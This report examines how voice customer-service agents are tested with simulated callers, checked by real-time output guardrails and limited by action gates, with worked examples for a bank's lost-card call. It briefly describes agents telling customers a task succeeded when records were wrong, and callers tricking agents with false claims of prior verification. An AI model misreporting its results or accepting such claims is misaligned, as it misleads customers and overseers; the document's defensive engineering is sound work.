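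These accent figures are hard to interpret because each accent belongs to a different persona. For example, one caller with a Bengali accent speaks slowly and sounds far from the microphone, while the caller with a French accent is hurried and annoyed. Bogavelli and colleagues criticise τ-Voice for this and vary the accent separately from the caller's personality. They ran twelve agents on 213 scenarios about air travel, human resources in healthcare and IT support. To test accent and noise, they ran 90 of these scenarios three times each with a French accent, with coffee-shop noise and with both.

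Noise reduced task completion by an average of 10 points for cascades and 4 for speech-to-speech models. The French accent alone also reduced completion for cascades by 10 points, and the two conditions together reduced it by 19, while the average for speech-to-speech models stayed within 5 points of its clean result. This is plausibly because a cascade's language model receives only the recogniser's transcript, not the audio. However, robustness varied widely among cascades, with noise or accent causing a significant drop on 11% of measurements for the most robust and 87% for the least. A company may therefore gain as much from a better cascade as from switching to a speech-to-speech model. The results cover only three speech-to-speech models and one accent.

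Noise affected turn-taking more consistently than task completion. Across all conditions and agents, 81% of turn-taking measurements showed a significant decline. Speech-to-speech models could often still complete the task, but they interrupted more or left longer silences.

Background speech disrupts agents much more than other noise. In VAmoS Energy, Meyer and colleagues placed callers in a quiet room, near a street, in a café or beside a television playing a technology news programme. Agents completed 38.7% of calls from the quiet room, 41.4% from near the street, 27.4% from the café and 8.6% from beside the television. Nine of the fourteen agents completed fewer than 5% of the television calls.

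The traces show that the broadcast disrupted calls because agents treated it as the caller's words, answered it, or cancelled their own replies when the presenter spoke. Street noise did no visible harm, probably because traffic contains no words to confuse with a request.

Some of this damage may be avoidable. Meyer and colleagues connected the agents themselves, running OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and switching off noise removal in another vendor's product. The 8.6% therefore applies to these configurations, and a vendor might do better with its own. But the test revealed a serious weakness that a bank would have missed by testing only in silence or with traffic noise.

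### Following rules without finishing the task

The low completion rates in VAmoS Energy also reflect how Meyer and colleagues chose the tasks. They started with 112 single requests, such as switching to paperless bills, and built longer calls by adding requests one at a time. After each addition, a program that encoded the company's policy checked that the new request was still valid after the earlier ones. This produced 2,008 possible calls.

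The researchers then ran a reference agent on a sample. It completed 94 of 112 calls with a single request, but only 27 of 106 with four requests. They used these results to predict which combinations would be hard and selected 100 of them. Of those, 64 had four requests and none had only one.

On this selection, the fourteen agents completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of calls. The rate fell from 56.3% for calls with two requests to 23.8% for calls with four. After a caller confirmed an action, the agent sometimes failed to carry it out because the caller had already moved on to the next request. A company whose customers mostly ask for one thing should expect better results, but testing only single requests could lead a company to badly overestimate how its agent handles calls with several.

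Agents failed much more often at changing accounts correctly than at respecting the identity check. They passed the test for access before verification in 99.0% of graded calls but made exactly the required account changes in only 54.8%. In 44.4% of calls, agents respected the access restriction but got the account changes wrong.

The 99.0% is less impressive than it looks because the tools themselves refused access to an account until verification succeeded, which left the agents little opportunity to fail. An agent that failed to verify the caller also passed if it disclosed nothing. Reporting only this figure would therefore be misleading if a bank's agent was turning away legitimate customers.

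Bogavelli and colleagues found a different imbalance, between completing the task correctly and holding a tolerable conversation. To pass on accuracy, a call had to reach the correct final state, stay faithful to policy and include clear, correct speech. To pass on experience, it had to have good timing, make progress and keep replies short. No agent passed more than half its calls on both measures. The most accurate one, a cascade using GPT-5.4, passed 50% of its calls on accuracy but less than 1% on experience, mainly because of poor timing. When it used a tool, the caller waited more than five seconds on average.

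The same cascade performed inconsistently across repeated attempts at a scenario. It succeeded at least once in five attempts in 81% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of succeeding all five times averaged 22% across scenarios. This 59-point gap is larger than the twelve agents' median gap of 44 points.

Bogavelli and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent grading could explain such variation. For the measures that a language model graded, differences between repeated conversations accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated gradings of the same conversation for 6% to 38%. Most of the inconsistency came from the conversations, so a bank that runs each scenario once would learn little about any particular scenario, even with a perfect grader.

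### When the simulated caller makes a mistake

The simulated caller can also behave differently from one attempt to the next. Meyer and colleagues found that callers sometimes skipped a request, hung up while the agent was working, or supplied a figure they were meant to ask for. An early hang-up makes the agent look worse, but skipping a request or supplying the figure can make it look better.

Ray and colleagues had two people check 91 failed calls for such errors. The reviewers attributed the first critical error to the caller in 14 calls, including four where the caller ended the conversation too early. Most failures were therefore the agents' own, but the reviewers did not examine successful calls, where an overly helpful caller might have helped a weak agent succeed.

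Bogavelli and colleagues check the simulated caller before they grade the agent. One model compares the caller's behaviour with its assigned goal, and another checks the audio to confirm that the synthesiser spoke the intended words. If either check fails, the software discards the conversation and runs it again. Across four agents, this happened in 12.0% of trials. Almost all of the reruns occurred because callers departed from their goals, and fewer than 4% were due to speech errors.

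Discarding calls for caller errors can itself bias the results, because the agent's behaviour may have caused those errors. In VAmoS Energy, for example, an agent built on the Vapi platform used filler phrases while its tools ran, and the simulated caller often hung up despite instructions to wait. Meyer and colleagues blamed the caller and removed 85 of the agent's 300 calls for caller errors. Together with a few other exclusions, this raised the agent's completion rate from 14.7% to 20.5% and moved it from last place to eleventh. Some real customers would also hang up on an agent that kept saying "one moment", so the lower figure is not obviously wrong.

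They excluded 402 of 4,200 calls: 305 with caller errors, 60 with incorrect verdicts and 37 in which the platform lost the session. Only 36 of the excluded calls had passed, so the overall completion rate rose from 27.2% to 29.1%. The top five agents kept their order. They found no wrong verdicts in a balanced sample of 72 calls, but among 116 suspicious calls they found 43 that the grader had wrongly failed and one that it had wrongly passed.

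In DuplexWorld, by contrast, Bhosale and colleagues measure how well callers keep to their goals but never use the result to exclude a call. This avoids selective deletion, but some of the callers' mistakes then count against the agents.

He and colleagues use a more specific check, measuring how often the simulated caller delivers the intended interruption, how often it does so at the right moment, and how often it properly answers the agent's questions. Timing matters because an instruction to cancel a task tests something different if it arrives after the task has finished.

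Even a caller that follows its instructions is a poor judge of success, since 54.2% of the calls that VAmoS Energy's callers considered successful failed grading. Testers should therefore use the caller's satisfaction to measure how the conversation went, and the records to decide whether the task succeeded.

### Do simulated callers behave like customers?

A simulated caller may follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a customer. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory. Its accent comes from a synthesiser, and its goal is precisely defined. Real customers may misunderstand their own problem, lose their temper or mention something no tester considered. An agent could do well with synthetic callers even if it can handle only a narrow range of behaviour.

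Simulated tests can also be harder than real calls. Simulated callers in τ-Voice withhold details until the agent asks, whereas many customers would volunteer their card number at once. Meyer and colleagues chose difficult tasks. Without a comparison with real calls, a bank cannot tell whether customers will be harder or easier to serve than the simulated callers.

Another concern is that a model might perform better when the simulated caller is a copy of itself. VAmoS Energy offers a rough check, because Gemini 3.1 Live played the caller and was also one of the fourteen agents. It ranked eighth, so it had no obvious advantage.

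Researchers have tried to answer the objection by asking people to rate the callers. Seven reviewers listened to 50 of Bogavelli and colleagues' airline calls and read the transcripts. They judged whether a real customer could plausibly say such things, whether the voice seemed human, and whether the caller kept to its goal. All 50 calls passed on all three questions. This is good evidence that individual callers were believable, but much weaker evidence that the set as a whole resembled the people who phone the company, who could have different problems, accents and tempers.

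Tests can use recorded human speech instead of a synthetic voice. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 recordings of spoken requests from 12 people, including native English speakers and speakers with Korean and Russian backgrounds. Most of the speakers used the microphones built into their everyday devices. The recordings contain fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts and corrections, and the agents had to respond with the right tool calls.

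The best of six agents, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, completed 60% of the requests. Corrections were especially difficult. If someone asks for a flight to New York and then says "make that Boston", the agent has to discard the first destination. GPT-Realtime completed 59% of such requests, and a cascade built from OpenAI models completed 18%. There were only about twenty of these requests, so each one changes the score by roughly five points, but the gap between the two agents is much larger.

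Agents in the recordings also acted too soon. xAI's Grok called a tool before the person had finished speaking in 41.6% of cases, compared with 10.8% for GPT-Realtime. If a caller changes their mind halfway through a sentence, the agent might already have acted on the first half. Testers could miss this problem if their simulated callers speak in neat sentences.

Recordings are limited too, because they cannot respond when the agent asks an unexpected question. The speakers in Lin and colleagues' study were also acting out scenarios the researchers had given them. Another benchmark, APEX-Voice by He and colleagues, offers a compromise. It selects the next recorded line according to how far the task has progressed, so the order of the conversation can vary even though the voice is fixed in advance.

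Companies that have recordings of customer calls can also replay the customer's side to a new agent. The voices are real and the mix of problems is realistic, but replay stops working once the conversation takes a different course. If the original employee asked for a postcode and the agent asks for a card number, the recording still plays the postcode. Replay therefore suits tests of speech recognition and of individual turns. To test a whole call, a company could take the customer's problem and the starting records from a real case and have a simulated caller act it out. That would preserve the mix of problems, but the caller's behaviour would again be synthetic.

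### Simulated scores and live conversations

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides some evidence of how simulated results relate to live ones. Its overall index, described in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, gives equal weight to four results, including the τ-Voice score and the agents' rate of task success in live conversations with people.

*Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), the announcement by the model's developer, SpaceXSI, reports the live results from these tests. Grok Voice 3.0 succeeded at 94.8% of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Live at 89.1% and GPT-Live-1 at 87.4%. Grok's live success rate was 23 points higher than its 71.6% on τ-Voice, the simulated test. GPT-Live-1 scored about the same as Grok on τ-Voice but 7 points lower in the live test.

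The order of two OpenAI models appears to reverse between simulated and live tests. OpenAI ranks GPT-Live-1 first among the models it compared on simulated customer-service calls. In live tests, however, its older GPT-Realtime-2.1 had a success rate of 91.5% in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026), higher than GPT-Live-1's rate in October. The dates and the models' settings differ, so this is only a hint that simulated rankings may not hold with people.

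The live and simulated calls involved different tasks, and τ-Voice deliberately adds noise and interruptions, so the higher live rates do not show that simulated callers are unrealistically difficult. To separate the effect of the caller from that of the task, testers would have to give people and simulated callers the same goals, records and grading.

Figures from a working call centre are even less like a controlled comparison. 杨 reports that Starlink, the satellite internet service, uses Grok Voice for about 20,000 customer calls a day and resolves around 70% of them without a person. That rate is close to the model's τ-Voice score, but the similarity probably means little, because a call can end without a person stepping in even if the agent made the wrong change, which τ-Voice would count as a failure.

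A bank could run the comparison on a small sample of its own live lost-card calls. It would grade them with the same four assertions it used in simulation, then compare how often each assertion failed in the two settings. If live callers often failed the identity check because they gave an old address, for instance, and no simulated caller had done so, the testers would know to add that scenario.

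## Real-time checks on what the agent says

Even an agent that does well in simulation will break the company's rules in some of its replies to real customers. Real-time checks are meant to stop those replies during the call.

A bank can also write its rules into the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the language model reads before every reply. A rule such as "Do not reveal an address until the caller is verified" makes a leak less likely, but the prompt cannot block the reply if the model writes the address anyway. A real-time check runs outside the agent's model, and ordinary software can use its result to block the reply.

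ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*, a manual from a company that sells voice agents, recommends putting the most critical rules in both places. A bank can write a rule in plain language, such as a ban on recommending investments. A small language model then checks every reply against the rule and returns "block" or "allow". Because a language model applies the rule, the check can misinterpret it or miss the same mistakes the agent does.

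### Waiting for the verdict or speaking first

In blocking mode, the agent stays silent until the check approves the reply, which ElevenLabs says adds 200 to 500 milliseconds of delay. In streaming mode, the agent starts speaking while the check runs. This adds no delay, but the caller may hear the start of a forbidden reply, often less than 500 milliseconds, before the software cuts it off.

An agent says one or two words in half a second. The speech synthesiser described in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) averaged 358 words in 125 seconds on long English passages, or about 2.9 words a second. One or two words of investment advice do no harm, but a single "yes" leaks information when an impostor guesses an address and asks whether it is right.

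Amazon Web Services offers the same choice for text. Its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which holds back each piece of a reply until the scan is complete, and an asynchronous mode, which sends each piece immediately. The asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because the words would already have been sent.

ElevenLabs recommends blocking for text agents and streaming for voice agents, where callers notice every delay. It lets customers set the mode for each check. A bank could use blocking for the rule about disclosing account details and streaming for rules where a few words that break the rule would do little harm. However, any blocking check delays the whole reply.

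How long a blocking check takes depends on the model and on how the company runs it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the blocking checks that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, in a study that did not involve voice. The latency budget, or time limit, for these checks required at least 90% of verdicts to arrive within 100 milliseconds. Models on other companies' servers could not meet this consistently, so Uber runs its own. Its model writes only one token (a word or piece of a word) as its verdict and reuses stored computation for the instructions, which make up about 93% of its input.

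At loads of up to 50 requests a second, 90% of verdicts arrived within about 60 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took more than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 requests a second. These times exclude delays from the network and the rest of the application, so a caller would wait somewhat longer.

The fastest model in an early comparison was a poor choice because it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the model Uber deployed approved 99% to 100%. The fastest model had a median delay of 81 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the deployed model.

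### Which words the caller hears

OpenAI's software for building voice agents uses streaming mode and, by default, checks the transcript of a reply every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete. Developers can change the interval or check only at the end. Amazon's default for text is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A shorter interval catches a violation sooner but requires more checks. OpenAI's *Guide* to the Python version of its software gives performance as the reason for not checking every word.

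The design relies on the model producing text faster than the voice can speak it, so that the check reaches a word before the caller hears it. Whether it does so in time depends on where the violation falls in the reply. Suppose the bank's check forbids reading out the address on file to an unverified caller, and assume that:

- the model writes 50 characters of transcript a second
- the voice starts when the transcript does and speaks 2.9 words a second
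- each check takes 0.3 seconds, and the speech stops as soon as a check fails.

If a check runs after *n* characters, its result arrives *n*/50 + 0.3 seconds into the reply, and by then the caller has heard 2.9 × (*n*/50 + 0.3) words. The first check runs at 100 characters, so its result arrives after 2.3 seconds, when the caller has heard between six and seven words.

Suppose the agent says, "I'm sorry to hear that. I've found your card, and I can send a new one to 12 Mill Lane in Norwich. It will arrive in 14 business days." The address ends at the 97th character, so the first check includes it. When the verdict arrives, the voice is still on the word "found" and would not reach the address for another three and a half seconds, so the caller hears none of the address.

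Replies that begin with the address turn out worse:

| Reply to an unverified caller | Check that finds the address | Verdict | Heard by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply above, with the address near the 100th character | At 100 characters | 2.3 s | "I'm sorry to hear that. I've" and part of "found" |
| "It's 12 Mill Lane in Norwich. Is that still right?" | At the end, after 50 characters | 1.3 s | "It's 12 Mill" and most of "Lane" |
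| A long reply that begins "It's 12 Mill Lane in Norwich, and" | At 100 characters | 2.3 s | The whole address |

The long reply leaks more than the short one because it isn't checked until it reaches 100 characters. With an interval of 25 characters, the first verdict would arrive after 0.8 seconds, and the caller would hear only "It's 12" and the start of "Mill", but the bank would have to run about four times as many checks.

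If the transcript grew only as fast as the voice spoke, about 13 characters a second, even the first reply would leak the address. The first check would return a result after about 8 seconds, but the voice would have finished saying the address at 7.6 seconds. OpenAI accordingly says only that its method "often" stops unsafe words before the user hears them. Real timings also depend on how much audio the software has sent ahead to the caller's phone and whether it can still discard that audio.

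### Tokens, sentences and whole replies

A check that runs every 100 characters can cut a sentence off anywhere, and a fragment such as "I can waive the" gives it little to judge. Researchers have tested other schedules on text, running the check after every token, after every sentence, or once on the whole reply. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a check on the whole reply has all the context but runs only after the reply is complete, while a check on each token runs early but has to judge fragments.

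Their system holds each sentence in a buffer while the agent's model writes the next one. During that time, the check examines the user's request and everything written so far, and the software releases the buffered sentence only if the check approves. This is blocking mode applied one sentence at a time, but most of the wait overlaps with the writing of the next sentence.

On the timeline above, this method would leak nothing. The model finishes "I'm sorry to hear that" after about half a second, the check takes 36 milliseconds, and the voice then needs 1.7 seconds to speak the sentence. The check rejects the sentence with the address before the voice has finished. If a reply opened with the address, the voice would never start speaking. The caller waits an extra half second at the start of each reply, roughly the delay that ElevenLabs gives for blocking mode. With a speech-to-speech model,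 the software would have to hold back the audio of each sentence until its transcript had passed the check.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, check every token but reduce the problem of fragments by forecasting. Most streaming checks estimate whether the text so far is already harmful. Theirs estimates how harmful the finished reply is likely to be:

V(*x*, *y*) = the average of O(*x*, *y* + *z*) over likely continuations *z*

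Here *x* is the user's request, *y* is the reply so far, and O is a judge's score for the completed reply, from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). To create training data, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations of a partial reply, scored all sixteen with a judge, and took the average. The trained check predicts this average without writing any continuations during the conversation. In their evaluation, the check flagged a reply only after two unsafe predictions in a row.

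Their example is "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but probably leads to some. A bank's equivalent would be "The address we have on file is". A forecasting check could stop the agent there, before it says the house number, but the check would need training on the bank's own rules.

The published results for the three schedules all come from text systems:

| Check | Runs on | Accuracy | Time taken |
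|---|---|---|---|
| Kavumba and colleagues | Each token | 92.6% of unsafe replies flagged on time, 2.5% late, 4.9% missed; 4.5% of difficult safe replies wrongly flagged | 2.4–9.5 ms per decision across the checks they timed |
| Yu and colleagues | Each sentence | 90.5% of unsafe replies flagged within two sentences; 7.4% of safe replies wrongly flagged | 36 ms per check |
| Pal and colleagues | Each whole message | 4.7% of forbidden messages wrongly approved; 3.6% of permitted ones wrongly blocked | About 60 ms or less for 90% of verdicts |

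These accuracy figures don't show which schedule is best, because each study used different data and a different definition of success. Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the reply. A check that stops a reply at its fifth sentence, just as it becomes harmful, therefore fails their two-sentence test. A check that flags the second sentence passes, even if the first was harmful and the user has already read it.

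Kavumba and colleagues count a flag as on time if it comes by the end of the harmful sentence, a measure that is closer to what a caller would experience. By then, a user reading the text as the model wrote it might have seen most of the sentence, but a caller would usually have heard less because the voice lags behind the text.

The time a check adds depends on whether the agent waits for it. Yu and colleagues replayed replies that averaged 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces. Stopping for a 36-millisecond check after each piece added 576 milliseconds in total. When each check ran while the model wrote the next piece, only the last check caused a delay, of 36 milliseconds. This required the model to take longer to write a piece than the check took to examine it. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote pieces faster than the checks could examine them, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

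Yu and colleagues also ran checks designed for complete replies on partial ones. On their own test set, three of the four open models designed for complete replies wrongly flagged 45% to 59% of safe replies at some point. A bank that ran such a check every 100 characters could therefore interrupt a large share of its good replies, even if the check had done well on complete ones.

Catching more violations usually means more false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained their check on the most harmful of the sixteen continuations instead of their average, it flagged 95.1% of unsafe replies on time, but its false alarm rate on difficult safe replies rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

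The wording of the rules can matter as much as the schedule. Uber's check approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked when it was given only a general description of the agent, and 4.7% when it was given a refined list of what users may ask and what the agent may say. With only a list of forbidden behaviour, it approved 49.0%, because nobody can list every subject outside an agent's job. This evidence suggests that a bank should describe what its card agent may discuss, instead of only banning investment advice and other topics one by one.

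Yu, Kavumba and their colleagues trained and tested for general harms, such as violence and illegal activity, which have little to do with a customer's call about a lost card. They leave audio for future work, since harmful sound may have no clear sentence boundaries.

For rules about exact wording, a bank can use a program instead of a model. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a program that searches text for fixed patterns as it arrives and withholds the piece that completes a match. The next piece can change how the last one should be read, because "cat" looks like a complete word until an "s" follows. Frost proves that, for a defined set of patterns, the program always makes the same decision as one that rereads the whole reply each time a piece arrives, however the text is divided. Tests on 101,653 cases found no disagreement between the two.

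Such a program misses paraphrases, and it cannot take back text it has already released. If the pattern is the full address and the text arrives word by word, the voice will say "12 Mill Lane in" and the program will withhold only "Norwich". The bank would do better to use just the house number and street as the pattern, or to release text only in whole sentences.

### What happens after a check fires

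When a check detects a problem, the software can end the call, request a new reply from the model, replace the reply with a fixed message, or transfer the caller to a person.

ElevenLabs ends the call by default. To the caller, this seems like a dropped line, and the explanation goes into the company's logs. They can call back, but they have to start again, and in the lost-card call the card may still be active in the meantime. Hanging up also doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions. If the agent has ordered a replacement and the check blocks its next sentence, the caller may not know that a card is on its way.

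Regenerating a blocked reply keeps the call going, but the caller hears silence in the meantime. ElevenLabs' software deletes the blocked reply, gives the model an extra instruction and has it try again up to three times. Under the timeline's assumptions, the lost-card reply takes 2.7 seconds to write and 0.3 to check, so each failed attempt adds 3 seconds of silence. If the first reply and all three retries fail, the caller waits 12 seconds and is then cut off. ElevenLabs warns that regeneration can be less predictable on voice calls and advises developers to end the call instead until they have tested regeneration thoroughly.

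Retell AI, another company that sells voice agents, replaces the blocked reply with a placeholder message and continues the call. The caller gets no answer, and asking again may produce the same placeholder. The checks add about 50 milliseconds. They cover a fixed list of topics, including harassment, gambling, and legal, medical or financial advice, so a bank could not use them to enforce its identity check.

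A transfer makes the caller wait in a queue, but it is the only one of these responses that brings in someone who can sort out the problem. ElevenLabs' system uses the extra instruction given before a retry to tell the model to use its transfer tool. The transfer therefore depends on the model following this instruction just after it has broken another one.

Retries, and therefore these transfers, are available only in blocking mode. In streaming mode, which ElevenLabs recommends for voice, a failed check can only end the call. A bank using this system has to choose between faster replies and being able to retry or transfer after a failed check. OpenAI's software avoids this choice by interrupting the reply and notifying the developer's application, which can then handle the failure. The caller may still have heard half a sentence, so the application would need to explain the interruption.

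### False alarms over a whole call

A false alarm rate that is small for each reply can still affect many calls. If a check wrongly flags a proportion *f* of good replies, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a call with *n* good replies is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a rate of 0.5% and ten good replies per call, the check would wrongly interrupt 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, of calls.

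False alarms may cluster within calls, for instance when the check flags a customer's surname as an insult. Clustering lowers the share of calls affected, to as little as 0.5% if every reply in an affected call triggers the check. The share cannot exceed ten times 0.5%, or 5%, so the figure for independent false alarms is close to the worst case.

Running several checks on each reply increases the risk of wrongly interrupting a call. Five independent checks that each flag 0.5% of good replies would wrongly interrupt 22% of ten-reply calls. Keeping wrongful interruptions to 1% of such calls would require all the checks together to flag no more than about 0.1% of good replies.

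The rates in the published studies are far above that. Checks would interrupt 31% of ten-reply calls at Pal and colleagues' rate of 3.6%, and 54% at Yu and colleagues' rate of 7.4%. These rates overstate the problem for a bank, because the tests include many borderline messages and most replies about a lost card are routine. Uber reports a rate below 1% in production, but even at 1%, checks would interrupt 9.6% of ten-reply calls.

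Most alarms can be false even if the check is good at finding violations. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 replies break a rule, and that the check catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It will stop 19 bad replies and 50 good ones, so 72% of its alarms will be false. If each alarm ends the call, the bank will hang up on 50 customers because of false alarms. That may be justified to keep account details from an impostor, but hardly to prevent an off-topic remark. The same check is much easier to justify if each alarm only delays the caller by three seconds.

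A bank can measure its own rate before it lets a check interrupt anyone. Uber first runs each new set of rules in "shadow mode", where the check evaluates live messages but cannot block them. A stronger model then labels a sample of those messages without access to the check's results, and people review the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree. Human review is necessary because a high block rate could come from a bad check or a bad agent.

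### A false fee and a misread digit

Suppose the agent says, "There's a £15 charge for the replacement," but this customer's account includes free replacements. A check for harmful content or forbidden subjects wouldn't catch this error, because the sentence is polite and on topic, and its wording doesn't show that the amount is wrong.

The fee depends on the account, so the bank can't write a single amount into the rule, and the check needs the customer's record. OpenAI's Python software passes the session's context to each check along with the agent's words, so developers could store the correct fee in that context. A short program could then block any reply that states an amount not in the record.

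That check would catch the £15, but it would also block a correct total that the agent had added up from two smaller charges. It would pass a genuine amount attached to the wrong service, such as the price of express delivery quoted as the price of the card. It would also miss errors caused by mistakes or gaps in the data. In VAmoS Energy, it would have approved the replies that repeated the account tool's zero arrears and left out the overdue payment plan.

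Detecting other serious errors in the lost-card call requires the same kind of data. A check needs the caller's verification status to recognise a leak, and the outcome of any freeze attempt to recognise a false "your card is frozen". It can't detect either error reliably from the agent's words alone.

A misread digit is even harder to catch, because the text is correct. If the transcript reads "Your confirmation code is 4419" but the voice says "four four nine one", checks on the transcript will miss the error, no matter what data they can use.

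Synthesisers do make such errors. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* tested six models on deliberately difficult expressions. The best scores in English were 82.8% for amounts of money, 78.7% for numbers, dates and times, and 61.5% for codes and addresses. Most expressions in ordinary calls are easier.

Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, measured voice agents in simulated calls about names, codes, dates and similar details. Between 2.1% and 4.1% of the agents' utterances differed from their transcripts clearly enough to confuse a listener. The differences included wrong digits, mispronunciations, and clipped or missing words. A model judged the utterances by comparing the audio with the text. On 60 test utterances, it found 75% of the real errors, and 80% of the errors it reported were real. The test sample deliberately contained more errors than usual, so in ordinary calls a larger share of the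 errors the model reported would be false.

Testers can look for misread digits before release, as Bogavelli and colleagues do with their measure of speech fidelity. The software could catch them during a call only if it produced the audio, transcribed it with a second recogniser, and compared the digits with the text before playing it. These steps would keep the caller waiting, and any mistake by the recogniser could block a correct reply. The bank could limit the check to sentences containing codes or amounts. An audio check could in principle also detect problems that no transcript shows, such as the cloned voices that *AudioGuard* (2026) lists among the risks of audio systems.

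Callers can sometimes check what the agent says. Ray and Barres instructed agents to spell or read back each detail, ask the caller to confirm it, and correct any mistake before saving the detail. This raised the share of tasks that agents completed under all three sound conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. The gain came from catching details the agent had misheard. The simulated callers did not have to recognise the agent's words from audio, so the experiment does not show how often people would notice a misread digit.

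Reading details back to the caller can also introduce errors. If the agent has the right card number but the synthesiser misreads it, the caller may "correct" a record that was already right. Callers can't recognise a wrong confirmation code by ear, so the bank would do better to send new codes by text message as well.

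## Restrictions on what the agent can do

An action restriction limits what the agent can do, regardless of what the language model outputs. For example, if a bank gives its agent no tool for moving money, the agent cannot make a transfer, whatever a caller says. A prompt instruction such as "never transfer money" is not an action restriction, because the model might not follow it.

Restrictions matter most when a company's tools carry out any correctly formatted request. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a text-based airline agent on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The cancellation tool in that test will cancel a booking even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error. The agent may then tell the customer that everything went well.

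### From missing tools to human approval

A bank has five main kinds of restriction to choose from. From the strictest to the loosest, they are:

1. Tools never provided. Riley, the card agent in VAmoS Bench, has no tool that moves money. It does have one that changes a card's status, and a bank worried about impostors unfreezing stolen cards could replace it with a tool that only freezes them.
2. Access limited to the verified caller's account. The bank's software tells each tool who the customer is, so the model can't reach anyone else's records even if it asks for them. The tools in VAmoS Energy had a related limit, since they refused access until verification succeeded.
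3. Value caps. The software refuses amounts or quantities above a limit, such as a second replacement for the same card.
4. A required order of steps. The software refuses to order a replacement until a freeze has succeeded.
5. Human approval. The software holds a request until an employee accepts it.

An agent that has no tool for an action cannot take that action on any call. If the agent has the tool but needs an employee's approval to use it, a fraudulent request can still go through when the employee fails to spot the fraud.

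Approval also has to leave a record that the agent can't create just by claiming it has approval. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on a group of AI agents that look up US drug labels. With instructions alone, the agents made 40 lookups without approval over 15 trials. When the paper's enforcement software, FORGE, blocked any lookup that had no recorded approval, unapproved lookups fell to zero, and the agents still reached the right answer in all 15 trials. The average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59. The agents obtained approval by calling another tool, so waiting for an employee would probably take much longer.

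### The order for 18,000 cups of water

A value cap can be as simple as a limit on the quantity in a fast-food order. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* (2025) reports that a customer "seemingly crashed" Taco Bell's drive-through AI by ordering 18,000 cups of water. The chain had introduced the technology at more than 500 US locations since 2023.

If the ordering tool refuses more than 50 drinks, an order for 18,000 can't reach the kitchen, however the model interprets the request. The cap has to apply to the running total, or the customer could order 50 drinks 360 times. The cap might not have prevented the crash if the software failed before calling the ordering tool.

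A cap of 50 would also block a genuine order for a large party. The restaurant could avoid this by passing orders above the cap to an employee instead of refusing them, which combines a cap with human approval.

Taco Bell kept using voice AI after the incident, and by July 2026 had it running at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*).

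### A gate for the lost-card call

A bank can combine all five kinds of restriction for the lost-card call. It gives the agent only the tools it needs for cards, and puts the other four restrictions in an action gate, the code that every tool call has to pass through:

```
# Kept by the bank's software for each call.
# The model cannot write to these values.
customer = none
failed_attempts = 0

verify(last_four, name, address_or_phone):
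    match = the customer whose record fits all three answers
    if match exists and failed_attempts < 3:
        customer = match
        return "verified"
    failed_attempts = failed_attempts + 1
    return "not verified"

before any other tool runs on a card:
    if customer is none:                     refuse
    if the card is not the customer's:       refuse
    if the tool is order_replacement:
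        if a replacement is already ordered: refuse
        if the card is not frozen:           refuse
        if the address is not on file:       hold for an employee
    run the tool
```

The verification result is stored outside the conversation, in `customer`. Only the `verify` function can set it, by comparing the caller's answers with the bank's records. If the result existed only in the conversation, a caller could say "your colleague already verified me" and the model might believe it. `verify` never reveals which answer was wrong, so the agent can't leak that to the caller. A real bank would also count failed attempts across calls, since an impostor can call back.

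Reddy and colleagues tested a case of this kind, in which a customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Their gate checked the booking record rather than relying on what the customer said. The agent handled the case correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

The gate still depends on the model to pass on the caller's answers. Riley's model sees the customer's record before verification, so it could mistakenly give `verify` the name and address from the record instead of the caller's answers, which would let an impostor pass. The bank therefore has to withhold the record from the model until the check succeeds.

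The bank also has to choose what happens when the gate fails. In Reddy and colleagues' system, a gate that crashes lets the tool call through, which avoids blocking good requests because of a software fault. For a bank, it is safer to refuse the tool call. The code above does this when information is missing, so it doesn't order a replacement card if it can't confirm that the old one is frozen.

The pseudocode applies the stricter freeze policy, which requires a completed freeze. It could not enforce the looser policy, because the card's record doesn't show whether the agent offered a freeze.

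### Rules enforced by code

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand for the airline agent. One checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, and another checks whether a baggage change follows the allowance rules. A third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the last blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the gates raised the success rate on 50 tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. Consistency improved even more, with the chance of five successes in five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

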